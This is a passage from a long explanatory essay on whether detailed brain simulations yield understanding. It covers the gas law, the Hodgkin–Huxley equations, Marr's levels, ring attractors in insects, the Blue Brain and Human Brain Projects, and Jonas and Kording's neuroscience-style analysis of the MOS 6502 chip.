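In very large collections of atoms, this "broken symmetry" produces crystals, magnets and superconductors (materials that carry current without resistance). Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they managed to do it, but they lacked an idea about how electrons behave together.

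A defender of replicas might reply that the 30 years show only how hard the problem was for people, and that a fast enough computer could have found superconductivity by simulation. Anderson thought it could not, because sharp changes such as freezing are strictly defined only for infinitely many particles. This seems too strong, since simulations of a few thousand particles do freeze into recognisable crystals. But someone still has to notice what has appeared, as with rhythms in a simulated brain. Anderson was cautious about extending his argument to biology and culture, where he thought there might be "no useful parallel" with physics.

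### Why three numbers can describe a gas

Gases are the best-known example of a huge number of parts following a short rule. Four litres of air at room temperature contain about 10²³ molecules, but its pressure P, volume V and temperature T obey PV = NkT, where N is the number of molecules and k is a constant.

The law follows from a short calculation. Suppose a molecule of mass m bounces between two walls a distance L apart, moving towards them at speed v. It hits a given wall every 2L/v seconds, and each hit changes its momentum by 2mv, so on average it pushes on the wall with a force of mv²/L. Adding up the forces from all N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives a pressure of Nm⟨v²⟩/V, where ⟨v²⟩ is the average of v² over the molecules and V is the volume. Temperature measures the same average, since m⟨v²⟩ = kT, so the pressure is NkT/V and depends on the individual speeds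 only through their average.

This works because the molecules are identical and soon lose all trace of their earlier motion. Swapping two of them changes nothing about the gas, so only the number of molecules at each speed matters. Each molecule collides several billion times a second, so the gas settles into the same spread of speeds however it started. With 10²³ molecules, chance variations in the average are only a few parts in a trillion.

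Helium, nitrogen and other thin gases all obey the same law. Physicists call this independence from microscopic detail universality, though they usually reserve the word for more surprising cases. For example, a liquid and its vapour become indistinguishable above a critical temperature. Just below it, the difference between their densities is proportional to roughly the cube root of how far the temperature is from the critical value. Some magnets lose their magnetism with the same exponent, although their atoms interact quite differently. Near the critical point, fluctuations extend over distances so much larger than an atom that only a few general properties affect the exponent, such as the number of dimensions of space.

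### Hodgkin and Huxley's four variables

Something similar happens in the membrane of a neuron. In 1952, Hodgkin and Huxley published equations for the spike in the squid's giant nerve fibre. The main one gives the rate at which the voltage V across the membrane changes:

```
C dV/dt = I − gNa m³h (V − ENa) − gK n⁴ (V − EK) − gL (V − EL)
```

C is the membrane's capacity to hold charge, and I is any current from outside. The remaining terms are the currents carried by sodium, potassium, and everything else that leaks through. The sodium current pulls the voltage towards ENa, about +50 millivolts, and the potassium current pulls it towards EK, about −77 millivolts. The constants gNa, gK and gL set the maximum strength of each current.

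The other three variables, m, h and n, lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the routes through the membrane are open. Each follows a rule of the same form, such as

```
dm/dt = α(V)(1 − m) − β(V)m
```

where α is the rate at which closed gates open and β is the rate at which open gates close. Both rates depend on the voltage. The cube makes the sodium current very sensitive to m. If m rises from 0.05 to 0.9, m³ grows almost 6,000 times.

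A small push to the voltage raises m within a fraction of a millisecond. Sodium flows in and raises the voltage further, which opens more gates, so the voltage climbs rapidly. Meanwhile, h falls and n rises, both more slowly than m. The fall in h shuts off the sodium, the rise in n lets potassium out, and the voltage drops back. Until h and n recover, the fibre can't easily fire again. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* sums this up as fast sodium in, slow potassium out, and treats the equations as a case where the same work provided both prediction and understanding.

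Hodgkin and Huxley measured the currents while holding the voltage fixed, and chose α and β to fit those measurements. They then calculated the spike, which they had not used in the fitting. We can also answer some questions without solving the equations. For example, pufferfish poison blocks the sodium current, so we can set gNa to zero. The other currents pull the voltage towards negative values, so there can be no spike.

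In 1961 the biophysicist Richard FitzHugh showed that two variables are enough to produce a threshold, a spike and a recovery. Knowing what to leave out required understanding the equations. Because m follows the voltage almost at once, and h falls about as much as n rises, one fast variable and one slow one can replace all four.

The equations are short for much the same reason as the gas law. Each square micrometre of the squid's membrane contains hundreds of similar sodium channels, and a channel's chance of opening depends on its present state and the present voltage, not on its earlier history. Three fractions can therefore replace a list of every channel. Neurons in a circuit are different, because each has its own connections and its synapses may carry the effects of years of experience. The researchers Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording later raised this objection to the gas analogy.

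### Marr's three levels

If neurons aren't interchangeable, we can't expect averages to explain a brain. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed starting from the task instead. Marr (1982), in *Vision*, distinguished three levels at which one has to understand any system that processes information:

- what it computes, and why that is the right thing to compute;
- the procedure it uses, and how it represents its inputs and outputs;
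- the hardware that carries out the procedure.

For the adder, the three levels are addition, the carry rule and the logic gates. Marr's earlier *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) had four levels because it separated mechanisms from hardware.

Marr used a shop's cash register to explain the "why". Buying nothing should cost nothing. Changing the order of the goods, or splitting them into two piles and paying for each separately, shouldn't change the total. Returning an item should cancel its price. He said these four conditions define addition, which is why the register adds, but a shop that cubed all the prices, added the cubes and took the cube root would also satisfy them. To rule that out, we also need n copies of an item to cost n times as much as one. Still, he was right that we can work out what the machine must do from the needs of the shop, without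 opening the machine.

Marr was arguing against the physiologist Horace Barlow, who had claimed in 1972 that describing what single nerve cells do, and how they influence each other, was enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system. Marr agreed that nothing else in the brain observes the cells. But he compared studying only neurons to trying to understand flight by studying only feathers, which make sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. He also thought it pointless to explain a fast Fourier transform, a standard way of splitting a signal into frequencies, in terms of the transistors of the computer running it.

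Marr's own example was the retina. He proposed that part of its job is to compute ∇²G ∗ I, which roughly means blurring the image I slightly and then comparing each point with its surroundings. Edges show up where the result changes sign. An engineer, Graham Nudd, had built a silicon chip that did the same computation. The retina and the chip have no parts in common, but at the top level the same formula describes both. Marr accepted that a physiologist would also want to know how the retina carries out the computation.

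This approach can go wrong if neurons can't carry out the best solution to a problem and use an easier but worse one instead. Marr thought this was probably the case when people judge an object's shape from its shading. The computer scientist Berthold Horn had worked out equations for doing this, and computers could solve them in simple cases, but people are quite bad at the task and may rely on simple assumptions that are often wrong.

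### The brain's compass

An animal's sense of direction is probably the strongest example in favour of principles. In 1984 James Ranck reported cells in the rat brain that each fire when the rat's head points in a particular direction, wherever the rat is standing. They keep working in the dark, although the direction each cell responds to slowly drifts.

In *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction*, Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues explained how a circuit could do this. We can picture the cells in a circle, ordered by the direction each one prefers. Neighbouring cells excite each other and distant ones inhibit each other, so the only stable pattern is a single bump of activity, whose position represents the animal's heading. Other cells become active only when the bump is at their position and the head is turning, say, to the right. They excite the compass cells just to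 the right of the bump, which makes it move. The faster the head turns, the faster the bump moves. Theorists call such a circuit a ring attractor.

Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, write the whole mechanism as one equation:

```
τ dh_j/dt = −h_j + (1/N) Σ_k [J_I + J_E cos(θ_j − θ_k) + v sin(θ_j − θ_k)] φ(h_k) + c
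```

Here h_j is the activity in cell j, which prefers the direction θ_j, and τ sets how quickly that activity fades without input. The function φ turns negative values into zero, and c is a constant input. J_I is negative and inhibits every cell equally. The J_E term excites cells with similar preferences and inhibits those with opposite ones. The last term in the brackets shifts the bump at a rate that depends on the turning speed v. When the animal isn't turning, J_I and J_E determine all 256 possible connections among sixteen cells, counting those from a cell to itself.

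Skaggs and colleagues drew the cells in a circle only to make the model easier to explain and didn't expect real cells to be arranged that way, but in fruit flies they are. *Spatial Navigation and the Central Complex* describes how Johannes Seelig and Vivek Jayaraman fixed a fly's head in place, let it walk on a floating ball, and recorded from a ring-shaped structure of 16 wedges in its brain. At certain headings, a bump of activity covered about five or six wedges. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* reports that a separate group of neurons carries turning signals and moves the bump in darkness, as the theory had proposed.

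A ring attractor can hold only one bump, because two would inhibit each other. Kim, Rouault and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, tested this by using light to switch on a second bump elsewhere on the ring. The original bump died away and the new one remained. According to the Simons Foundation's *In Fruit Fly Brain, A Ring for Navigation* (2017), Jayaraman called the circuit the "clearest, cleanest example that we have of a neural ring attractor".

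Experiments contradicted one prediction of the theory but not its basic idea. Theorists had assumed that a bump could rest anywhere on the ring only if the ring had a great many cells. In a small ring, they expected it to drift to a few favoured positions and fail to follow slow turns. The fly's ring is small, but Noorman and colleagues found no sign of this in the flies whose compasses worked best. They returned to the mathematics and found that a ring of N cells has N − 3 values of J_E at which the bump can rest anywhere. For six cells, these are 12, 4 and 2.4. A small ring does need more exact tuning than a large one, and it tolerates noise less well.

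The idea also applies beyond fruit flies. Pisokas, Heinze and Webb (2020), in *The head direction circuit of two insect species*, modelled the locust's circuit, which is wired differently from the fly's, and found that it can also work as a ring attractor. The fly's circuit responds faster to turns, while the locust's tolerates more noise. Petrucco, Lavian and colleagues (2023), in *Neural dynamics and architecture of the heading direction circuit in zebrafish*, found that zebrafish also have a bump of activity, which rotates when the fish turns and otherwise stays in place for many seconds. When Noorman and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet measured the connections between these cells in mammals.

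Heading is a single angle, though, and most of what a brain does is probably not so simple. Even for heading, the equation is incomplete. When researchers make what a fly sees disagree with how it moves, the bump may follow only partly, jump or become unstable, according to the review *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*. And biologists could confirm the theory only because they had mapped the parts, as they have since done for the fly's entire nervous system.

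### The "bag of tricks"

Some researchers expected far fewer successes of this kind. In the 1980s the neuroscientist Vilayanur Ramachandran argued that vision is a bag of tricks, shortcuts that evolution kept because they worked well enough. One of his examples was judging shape from shading, which people do in a way very different from Horn's equations. They see a disc that is lighter at the top as a bump, and the same disc upside down as a dent, because their visual system assumes that light comes from above. It judges "above" mostly by which way up the head is, not by gravity.

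Marvin Minsky, a founder of the artificial intelligence laboratory where Marr worked, took a similar view of thought in general. In *The Society of Mind* (1986), he wrote that the power of intelligence comes from our vast diversity, "not from any single, perfect principle".

Marr is usually remembered as an opponent of the view that some systems have no simple theory, but he gave one of the clearest statements of it. Marr (1977), in *Artificial Intelligence*, contrasted problems that have a clean underlying theory with problems that many processes solve together, where the interaction of those processes "is its own simplest description". He thought protein folding was probably a problem of the second kind. Only a few forces on the folding chain matter at any moment, but which ones matter keeps changing, so a theory that omits any of them may fail. AlphaFold, an AI system, now predicts protein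 structures very accurately, but The Transmitter points out that AlphaFold offers no explanation a person could reason with. This fits Marr's guess, though someone could still find a simple theory of folding.

Marr also had an example from vision. The psychologist Béla Julesz had proposed that people can tell two textures apart at a glance only if the textures differ in how often each brightness occurs, or how often each pair of brightnesses occurs at a given distance. But Julesz found textures that differed in their brightness pairs and still looked the same. Marr replaced the rule with a set of rather messy processes that group marks in the image, some of which seemed biased toward vertical or horizontal arrangements for no obvious reason. He thought evolution had added new visual abilities one at a time, and saw no reason for them all to follow from a single theory. He suggested that even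 English grammar might be a set of useful conventions rather than the product of deep principles.

*Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* likewise holds that evolved nervous systems follow no overarching principle of structural simplicity. Yet the paper studies insect brains for principles to use in robots.

### How to tell principles from tricks

The two views are closer than they look. Marr argued that evolution can add new abilities easily only if the system is roughly modular, so a bag of tricks may be nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. A trick can also have a short theory. According to Marr, a male housefly chasing a mate computes a couple of quantities from what it sees and uses them to steer, without building up a picture of the world. This is a special-purpose trick, but Marr listed an analysis of how houseflies steer by sight among his examples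 of clean theories.

The disagreement is over how much one theory can cover. Researchers can test this by widening the range of situations a theory has to handle and seeing how much they need to add to it. The carry rule for adding numbers, for example, stays the same length however many digits the numbers have. If a system is a bag of tricks, the list of rules should keep growing as the range widens, and each new rule should improve performance only a little.

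Mistakes in vision are also evidence. If vision relies on separate tricks, each should fail in its own way. For example, the assumption that light comes from above makes craters look like hills in photographs lit from below, but it doesn't affect how well someone judges distance with two eyes. If one principle explained how people judge both shape from shading and distance, damage to the mechanism or an unusual scene should often disrupt both, in ways the principle predicts.

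The ring attractor looks like a principle, since it appears to hold in flies, locusts and fish despite their different wiring. Texture vision looks more like a bag of tricks, since Julesz's short rule failed and a list replaced it. But Marr warned that failing to find a clean theory does not show that there isn't one, and a large program that works may contain a simple theory. The same uncertainty applies to von Neumann's example of recognising shapes, because the best working descriptions of that ability are trained neural networks with millions of weights or more.

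## 2005 onwards: simulating cortex in a supercomputer

If nobody can tell in advance whether a brain rests on principles or on tricks, researchers can build a model of it first and look for principles later. Henry Markram took this approach in the summer of 2005, when he and IBM launched the Blue Brain Project at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne in Switzerland. They set out to simulate a piece of a rat's cortex, the layered outer sheet of the brain, on what was then the world's fastest supercomputer.

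*Out of the Blue* (Lehrer, 2008) reports Markram's reasons for simulating cortex. Markram had made his name by recording from several connected neurons at once, and had found even two of them too complicated to make sense of. Neuroscientists were also collecting far more details than anyone could fit together. Markram wanted to model the brain because nobody understood it, and he said the best way to learn how a thing works "is to try to build it from scratch".

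This is the reverse of Marr's approach, which starts from the task. Markram thought a model had to start from reality. He told Lehrer that if a hundred modellers each wrote a program for some brain function, they would come up with a hundred different answers.

### Rebuilding the tissue

By 2008 the project had a running model of about 10,000 neurons. In 2015 Markram, Muller and colleagues published a bigger one in *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry*. The 2015 model represents 0.29 cubic millimetres of the area of a young rat's cortex that handles touch. *In silico voltage-sensitive dye imaging reveals the emergent dynamics of cortical populations*, a study that used the model, reports that it has 31,346 neurons, about 8 million connections and about 37 million synapses. Connected neurons therefore share four or five synapses on average, and fewer than 1% of possible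 connections exist.

A much larger model appeared in the journal eLife in January 2026. Reimann, Bolaños-Puchet and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part I, anatomy)*, describe how they built its anatomy. Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, add the electrical behaviour and run the model.

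| | 2015 reconstruction | 2026 model |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue | One small block of the touch area | The whole touch area except the part for the whiskers |
| Neurons | 31,346 | 4.2 million |
| Synapses between them | About 37 million | 13.2 billion |
| Types of neuron by shape | 55 | 60 |
| Types by shape and electrical behaviour | 207 | 208 |

The 2026 model has another billion synapses that bring in signals from the thalamus, which relays sensory information. The teams built both models in much the same way, from limited measurements and many inferences.

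To record the shapes of neurons, researchers stained individual cells with dye and traced their branches in three dimensions. The 2026 model uses 1,017 of these tracings. Software placed 4.2 million cell bodies in a digital atlas, following estimates of how densely each type of neuron occurs in each layer. For each cell body, it picked a tracing that fitted its location and turned the tracing to face the surface of the brain. Each tracing is therefore used for about 4,000 neurons on average, some of them with small variations.

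To simulate a neuron's electrical behaviour, the software splits the neuron into hundreds of short segments and gives each segment equations for its ion channels, much like those of Hodgkin and Huxley. Because nobody has counted the channels in every segment, a search program tried different channel densities, kept the best and varied them again until the model neuron fired like neurons recorded in the laboratory. The team did this for some of the neurons and gave the resulting densities to others of the same electrical type.

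The team had no wiring diagram either. The software found the places where one neuron's axon, its output fibre, came close enough to another neuron for a synapse to form. There are far more of these places than synapses, so the software deleted most of them until the numbers matched anatomists' measurements. According to *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity*, the density of synapses along an axon and the number of synapses per connection guided this step in the 2015 model. The tracings miss much of an axon beyond about a millimetre, so the 2026 model has a second set of rules, based on experiments in mice, for longer connections.

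**Synapse strengths.** Recordings from pairs of neurons show how strongly one affects the other, but they exist only for some combinations of neuron types. Isbister and colleagues adjusted the strengths in the model until simulated pairs responded as the recorded pairs had, and used averages from similar pairs where they had no recordings. For 27 kinds of connection, response sizes in the model and in the laboratory have a correlation of 0.99. This mainly shows that the adjustment worked, because the team checked the model against the same recordings it had used to set the strengths.

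The first simulations produced no activity. Neurons in the touch area normally receive signals from elsewhere in the brain, and Isbister and colleagues estimate that about two synapses are missing for every one in the model. To compensate, they fed a fluctuating input into every neuron. They set its strength separately for nine groups of neurons, so that each group's average firing rate was a fixed fraction of the rate measured in living animals.

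The builders had a rule that once they had set a parameter by comparison with single cells or pairs of cells, they would not change it to improve the behaviour of the whole network. This left only ten free parameters at the last stage, nine for the strength of the outside input and one for how noisy it was.

However, no synapse in the model corresponds to a particular synapse in a particular rat. The builders also borrowed data from mice, from adult animals and from other areas of cortex. The model represents a typical piece of tissue, not a replica in the sense of the thought experiment.

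### The ten-year promise

In 2008 Markram told Lehrer that the team should have a complete model of a rat brain within two years, and that he expected to model a human brain on a single machine within ten. He repeated the ten-year prediction for the human brain in a 2009 TED talk, and it was reported around the world.

In 2013 the European Union began funding the Human Brain Project, which grew out of Markram's vision. It eventually involved around 500 scientists and some €600 million over ten years, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. Destexhe (2021), a founding member of the project, objects in his commentary *In Silico, Computer Simulations from Neurons up to the Whole Brain* that simulating the human brain cell by cell was never the aim of the whole project. That work accounted for perhaps a tenth of the budget, and the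 rest went to simpler models, brain atlases, databases, and computer chips that imitate neurons.

In 2014 Markram and his two co-directors removed cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought and perception, from the project. More than 800 neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing the project's direction and leadership. After mediation, the project replaced the three directors with a larger board and brought cognitive neuroscience back. It also gave up on simulating a human brain at the level of cells. Its later whole-brain models use one set of equations for each small region, and some run on a laptop.

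The Human Brain Project ended in 2023. *Independent expert report*, an announcement by EBRAINS, the research infrastructure that continues the project's work, lists brain atlases, simulation platforms and personalised medicine among the achievements that outside experts recognised. One group used models of individual patients' brains in a large clinical trial to predict and improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery.

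Blue Brain carried on separately until the end of 2024, by then aiming to model a mouse brain. The project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* claims that it overcame most of the major obstacles to building model mouse brains semi-automatically. It also says that the models capture averages rather than exactly reproducing any one brain, and that little-known regions have only simplified models. *Press Resources* gives a final tally of 70 million neurons and 88 billion synapses. That is roughly as many neurons as a mouse has, and less than a thousandth of the number in a human brain. According to the project, a non-profit foundation has offered the models and software to other researchers since 2025.

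Markram did not keep his promise. The missed deadline shows only that the work was harder than he expected, not whether a finished simulation would have brought understanding.

### How would anyone know that it worked?

In November 2009 a rival group at IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain. Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer that the announcement was a scam, because the model neurons were far too simple. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung recounts this in *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a Scientific American excerpt from his book on connectomes. He argues that Markram had cast doubt on his own project too, since anyone can solve a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain. Seung thought Blue Brain's potentially fatal flaw was "the lack of a well-defined criterion for judging success". We could test a finished simulation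 of a human brain by talking to it, but that wouldn't help to show whether a half-built one is on the right track.

Noah Hutton, who spent ten years making a documentary about the project, describes a similar conversation in Scientific American's *The Fading Dream of the Computer Brain*. Seung asked Hutton how he would have known if the simulated activity he had seen on a screen was wrong. Hutton admitted that he wouldn't have.

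Realistic-looking activity is weak evidence that a simulation is right. Frégnac (2021), in *How Blue is the Sky?*, notes that the Blue Brain team was encouraged when waves of activity spread through its simulation as they do in living brains. But much simpler models also produce such waves. Jirsa (2021), in *Say What Was Not Said*, adds that most theorists could work out the waves' speed and shape from the layout of the network with pencil and paper. If so, the waves can be explained briefly, without the details Blue Brain included. Jirsa also notes that many different combinations of settings can give a brain the same function, so even a perfect match would not show that the settings were right.

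The 2026 model has to meet stricter tests. Isbister and colleagues simulated the flick of a whisker and compared the time course of each layer's response with recordings from rats, to within milliseconds. They tried 72 combinations of settings, and 21 passed the first check. They also report the model's errors, such as inhibitory neurons in layer 4 responding too late. The model could have failed these definite criteria, so Seung's objection is now weaker.

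These criteria still describe the model's activity, not what that activity achieves. The model has no body and no task, so nobody can say whether it does the job of a touch area. Jirsa, who defends Markram as a visionary, replies that neuroscientists can't yet define complex behaviour well enough to test any model of the human brain against it. That seems fair, but Blue Brain still has the problem, even though it shares it with other brain models.

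### Which details matter?

Fan and Markram (2019), in *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience*, argue that there is no scientific evidence that any kind of interaction in the brain can be ignored. In practice, every builder leaves something out. The 2026 model, for example, omits glia and the direct electrical connections that join some neurons. Its builders plan to add more over time, but deciding what to add first requires some idea of what matters.

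Christof Koch and Michael Buice suggested adding a mechanism only if a trained observer could tell the difference in some specific measurement. According to Frégnac, their review found that much of the detail in the 2015 model was probably irrelevant to some of its main results. Some of the numbers controlling the network's excitability came from much simpler models of how synapses release chemical signals.

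Seung's own worry was the guessed wiring. He expected biologists to find many cases in which neurons don't simply connect where they happen to touch, and if the wiring is wrong, so is the simulation. (Later simulations of the fruit fly's brain could start from a measured connectome.)

Reimann and colleagues have since compared their wiring with a block of mouse cortex in which electron microscopy shows the individual synapses. The rules worked well for one class of inhibitory neuron, whose targets follow from the shape of its axon. They failed for two others, one that preferentially connects on or near the target cell's body and one that preferentially connects to other inhibitory neurons. To reproduce the strong preference of the first, the team had to delete 97 percent of the possible contacts farther from the cell body.

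Seung was therefore right about the rules. But this is also some of the best evidence for Markram's argument that we learn by building. Researchers had to turn the belief that shape and position largely determine wiring into a definite procedure before anyone could see exactly where it failed, and by how much.

The team then built a second version of the model with the corrected wiring. After they readjusted the outside input, responses to a whisker flick were stronger in the upper layers and slightly weaker in the deep ones. Modellers can thus test whether a detail matters by running the model with and without it, but only if someone has thought of including that detail.

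### Understanding cells without understanding brains

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?* that people trying to emulate a brain need to understand much less about it than their critics suppose. They need to replace only what each cell does for the brain, which is to take in signals, change its internal state and send signals out. They can ignore most of a cell's complexity, such as the machinery it uses to reproduce or defend itself. Writing an artificial intelligence in the ordinary way requires finding algorithms that can replace nearly everything useful a brain does. Emulation avoids that task, but it would also require a sufficiently detailed scan of the brain and enough computing power.

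Hanson bets that cells are easier to model than brains. His evidence is that cells in the parts of the brain that researchers have emulated, such as the first stages of sight and hearing, seem to do something quite simple.

The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that modeling the cells can also be the hard part. It has only about 300 neurons, and biologists have known their connections for decades. But when Seung wrote, nobody had come close to simulating its whole nervous system, because there were no good models of its neurons. They fall into about 100 types, so a model of one neuron would almost always fit only that neuron and its twin on the other side of the body. A cortex has far more neurons of each type, so Hanson's bet is more reasonable there.

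Hanson's comparison also assumes that people must understand how to reproduce a brain's abilities before they can build an AI that has them. Trained networks are an exception. But if Hanson is right about emulation, his point helps the critics of replicas as much as the builders, because a working emulated brain would not show that anyone knew how it thinks.

### Would a perfect simulation explain anything?

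Hutton fears that computer models of the brain may become yet more black boxes, which perform tasks but "remain internally inscrutable". Bonini's paradox supports this concern, since a more complete model tends to be harder to understand. Fan and Markram, by contrast, hold that a detailed reconstruction consistent with the data "in itself forms a unifying theory of brain structure and function".

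A model that generates its wiring from rules compresses the tissue's structure as well as copying it. Picking out one neuron among 4.2 million takes 22 bits, so a list of the receiving neuron at each of the model's 13.2 billion synapses would need about 290 billion bits. The tracings, cell densities and placement rules that generate this wiring take up far less space. Fan and Markram stress that nobody can build a brain blindly, because experiments will never measure everything and builders have to fill the gaps with principles about how cells grow and connect.

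But these are principles of construction, which in Marr's terms describe the hardware. They predict where synapses are likely to be, but don't explain what the circuit computes or why that is useful to a rat. They may also leave out something essential. Jirsa warns that differences in strength between synapses of the same kind may store information, which a model would lose if it reproduced only the average and spread of those strengths.

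Destexhe defends bottom-up models by comparing them to statistical physics, which explains solids, liquids and gases by the interactions of molecules. Researchers have similarly explained several brain states as the result of many neurons acting together. His successful examples use simplified neurons, however, so they support starting from the parts, but they don't support including every detail.

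### The simulation as a test bench

Isbister and colleagues present their model as a tool to use alongside laboratory work, one that lets researchers read or change any component. This is the best case for detailed simulation, and it doesn't require the model to be a theory.

Researchers can use a simulation to check recording methods because they know every spike that occurs in it. An electrode in a living brain picks up spikes from many neurons at once, and software has to work out which cell produced each one. This method tends to miss small or quiet neurons, so it makes the average neuron seem more active than it is. A follow-up study placed virtual electrodes in the model and estimated that true average firing rates are only about 30 percent of what such recordings suggest. This fits the earlier whisker tests, in which the model responded most realistically when its neurons fired at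 between 10 and 50 percent of the recorded rates.

Researchers can change any part of a simulation, which helps them separate causes that are hard to separate in an animal. In one laboratory experiment, researchers used light to silence about 95 percent of the main excitatory neurons in layer 4 while they moved a whisker. This altered the response of excitatory neurons in layers 2 and 3, just above. But layer 4 can influence those neurons either by exciting them directly or by acting on inhibitory neurons in between. Silencing layer 4 shuts down both routes, so the experiment couldn't show which one was responsible.

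Isbister and colleagues first repeated the experiment in the model, and the response in layers 2 and 3 weakened, as it had in the animals. Then they left layer 4 active and cut only its direct connections to the excitatory neurons in layers 2 and 3. The response weakened by almost the same amount, which suggests that the loss of these direct connections explains the effect. When they cut other connections, those within layers 2 and 3 mattered about as much as those from layer 4, while those from layer 5 mattered much less and those from layer 6 hardly at all.

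The first step only reproduces a known result. The second explains something, because it rules out one of two possible causes and answers a "what if" question that laboratory work had left open. The explanation is limited, like finding out which wire in an adder passes on the carry without knowing that the circuit adds. It doesn't show what the upper layers compute from the signal, and the team had to run the model again to learn the effect of each further cut.

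The result also depends on the wiring and synapse strengths that the builders inferred. If their rules gave layer 5 too few connections to the layers above, its contribution in the model would also be too small. Biologists may soon be able to check this in mice bred so that light can silence layer 5. Isbister and colleagues know of no way to block the connections within layers 2 and 3 in an animal without also silencing the neurons they want to measure, so the simulation is the only evidence for that result.

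## 2017: neuroscience methods tried on a computer chip

Nobody can check an explanation of the brain against the right answer, because nobody knows it. In his 2002 essay "Can a biologist fix a radio?", the biologist Yuri Lazebnik avoided this problem by imagining how biologists would study a radio, which engineers already understand.

Schultz (2023), in *mSphere of Influence*, retells the story. Knowing no electronics, the biologists sort a radio's parts by shape, size and colour. Then they remove one part at a time and record what goes wrong. The radio falls silent without a certain part, which connects to a long metal rod. The radio works better the longer the rod is, and they take this as the evolutionary reason why it extends. They end up with a complete catalogue of the parts, the connections and the effect of each removal.

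They could use the catalogue to repair some radios. If a part has visibly burnt out, they could swap in a similar one. But a radio can also fail because an adjustable part is set wrongly, and then the catalogue is little help.

Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, contrasts these biologists with an engineer, who comes to understand the radio by tracing its circuit and drawing a diagram. But a diagram alone is not enough to understand the radio. Someone could use it to build a second radio and still be unable to adjust either one. To do that, the engineer also needs a theory of circuits.

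Brown then imagines neuroscientists who come across a computer. One photographs the heat coming off its parts. Another collects computers damaged by hammer blows and works out which damage goes with a missing picture. A third finds a spot on the processor that becomes active for certain numbers and announces the discovery of a number area. They also learn to diagnose broken disk controllers by comparing 25 faulty computers with 25 healthy ones. That is a success by Hayden's standard, which is whether research helps patients, but none of the neuroscientists can explain how the computer computes.

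### A chip with nothing hidden

Three years later, Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried something like this in practice. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that ran the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, the Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had already removed the chip's casing with hot acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 of its main transistors connect. A transistor is a switch that uses one electrical signal to turn another on or off. A simulation built from this map calculates the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run the original games.

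Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each. The games started up but could not be played, because the simulation was far too slow and nobody had reconstructed the joystick hardware.

They therefore had a software version of the replica in the thought experiment and a record of everything that happened inside it. They also had a correct and fairly short explanation of how the chip works. A clock signal sets the pace. The processor reads an instruction from memory, and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on or off. Registers, which hold one 8-bit number each, supply the data. The arithmetic unit, which contains an adder that follows the carry rule, adds or subtracts. The result goes to a register or back to memory, and the cycle starts again. Donkey Kong is a list of instructions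 in memory, and no part of the chip is specific to it.

### Sorting the transistors by their wiring

Jonas and Kording had earlier written a program that looks for cell types in a connectome by grouping components with similar connections at similar distances. They ran it on the part of the chip that holds three of the registers. One group contained the transistors that store a digit from one tick of the clock to the next. Two others consisted mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another group controlled when the registers exchange numbers with a shared set of wires.

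These roles are real, so the method did find something true. But the program only returned sets of transistors, and someone who knew the chip had to recognise what each set was for. Researchers who found such groups in a brain would probably call them cell types, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The groups also don't explain why a processor needs registers.

### The "Donkey Kong transistor"

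Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording did the same for every transistor. They disabled each one by leaving it permanently switched on, then checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

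(These add up to 3,511, so one of the published counts must be off by one.)

The 186 transistors whose removal stopped only one game belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, so none of them is specific to Donkey Kong or any other game. A neuroscientist who found neurons with the same effect would be tempted to say that they were specialised for one behaviour.

The 4-bit adder with the broken carry wire shows how the mistake can arise, because only some of its sums come out 4 too low. Suppose two games use only unaffected sums while starting up, but a third adds 6 and 7 and gets 9 instead of 13. If the third game uses that number to find its next instruction, it crashes. An experimenter would record that the wire is necessary for the third game only, although the wire's job has nothing to do with any game. If the programmers had placed the instructions elsewhere in memory, the same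 broken wire might have stopped a different game or none.

The other counts can mislead in the same way. Removing a transistor may stop none of the games even though the chip needs it for an instruction that they don't use while starting up. If removing a transistor stops all three games, it might belong to the clock, the decoder or anything else the games share. Jonas and Kording doubted that the results would carry over to other games.

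### Recording from the transistors

For the remaining methods, they left the chip intact and recorded its activity, counting each switch from off to on as a spike.

A tuning curve shows how often a neuron fires for each value of something in the outside world. Jonas and Kording plotted each transistor's switching rate against the brightness of the last pixel sent to the screen. A few transistors were much more active at a particular brightness, but none of the five they present directly sets the brightness. Jonas and Kording suspect that these transistors were more active at some stages of the game, when the picture was also brighter. Tuning curves are sometimes a good guide to function, as with the brain's compass cells, but in that case a theory and further experiments supported them.

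**Correlations.** "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" compared the spikes of 64 transistors. Most pairs had almost no correlation, which suggests that the transistors act independently. If they did, shuffling the recordings would not change how often many of them switch on together, but it changed this a great deal. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak correlations in pairs and strong correlations in groups in real neurons, and often hope to learn from it how neurons interact. The chip shows that very simple interactions can also produce this pattern.

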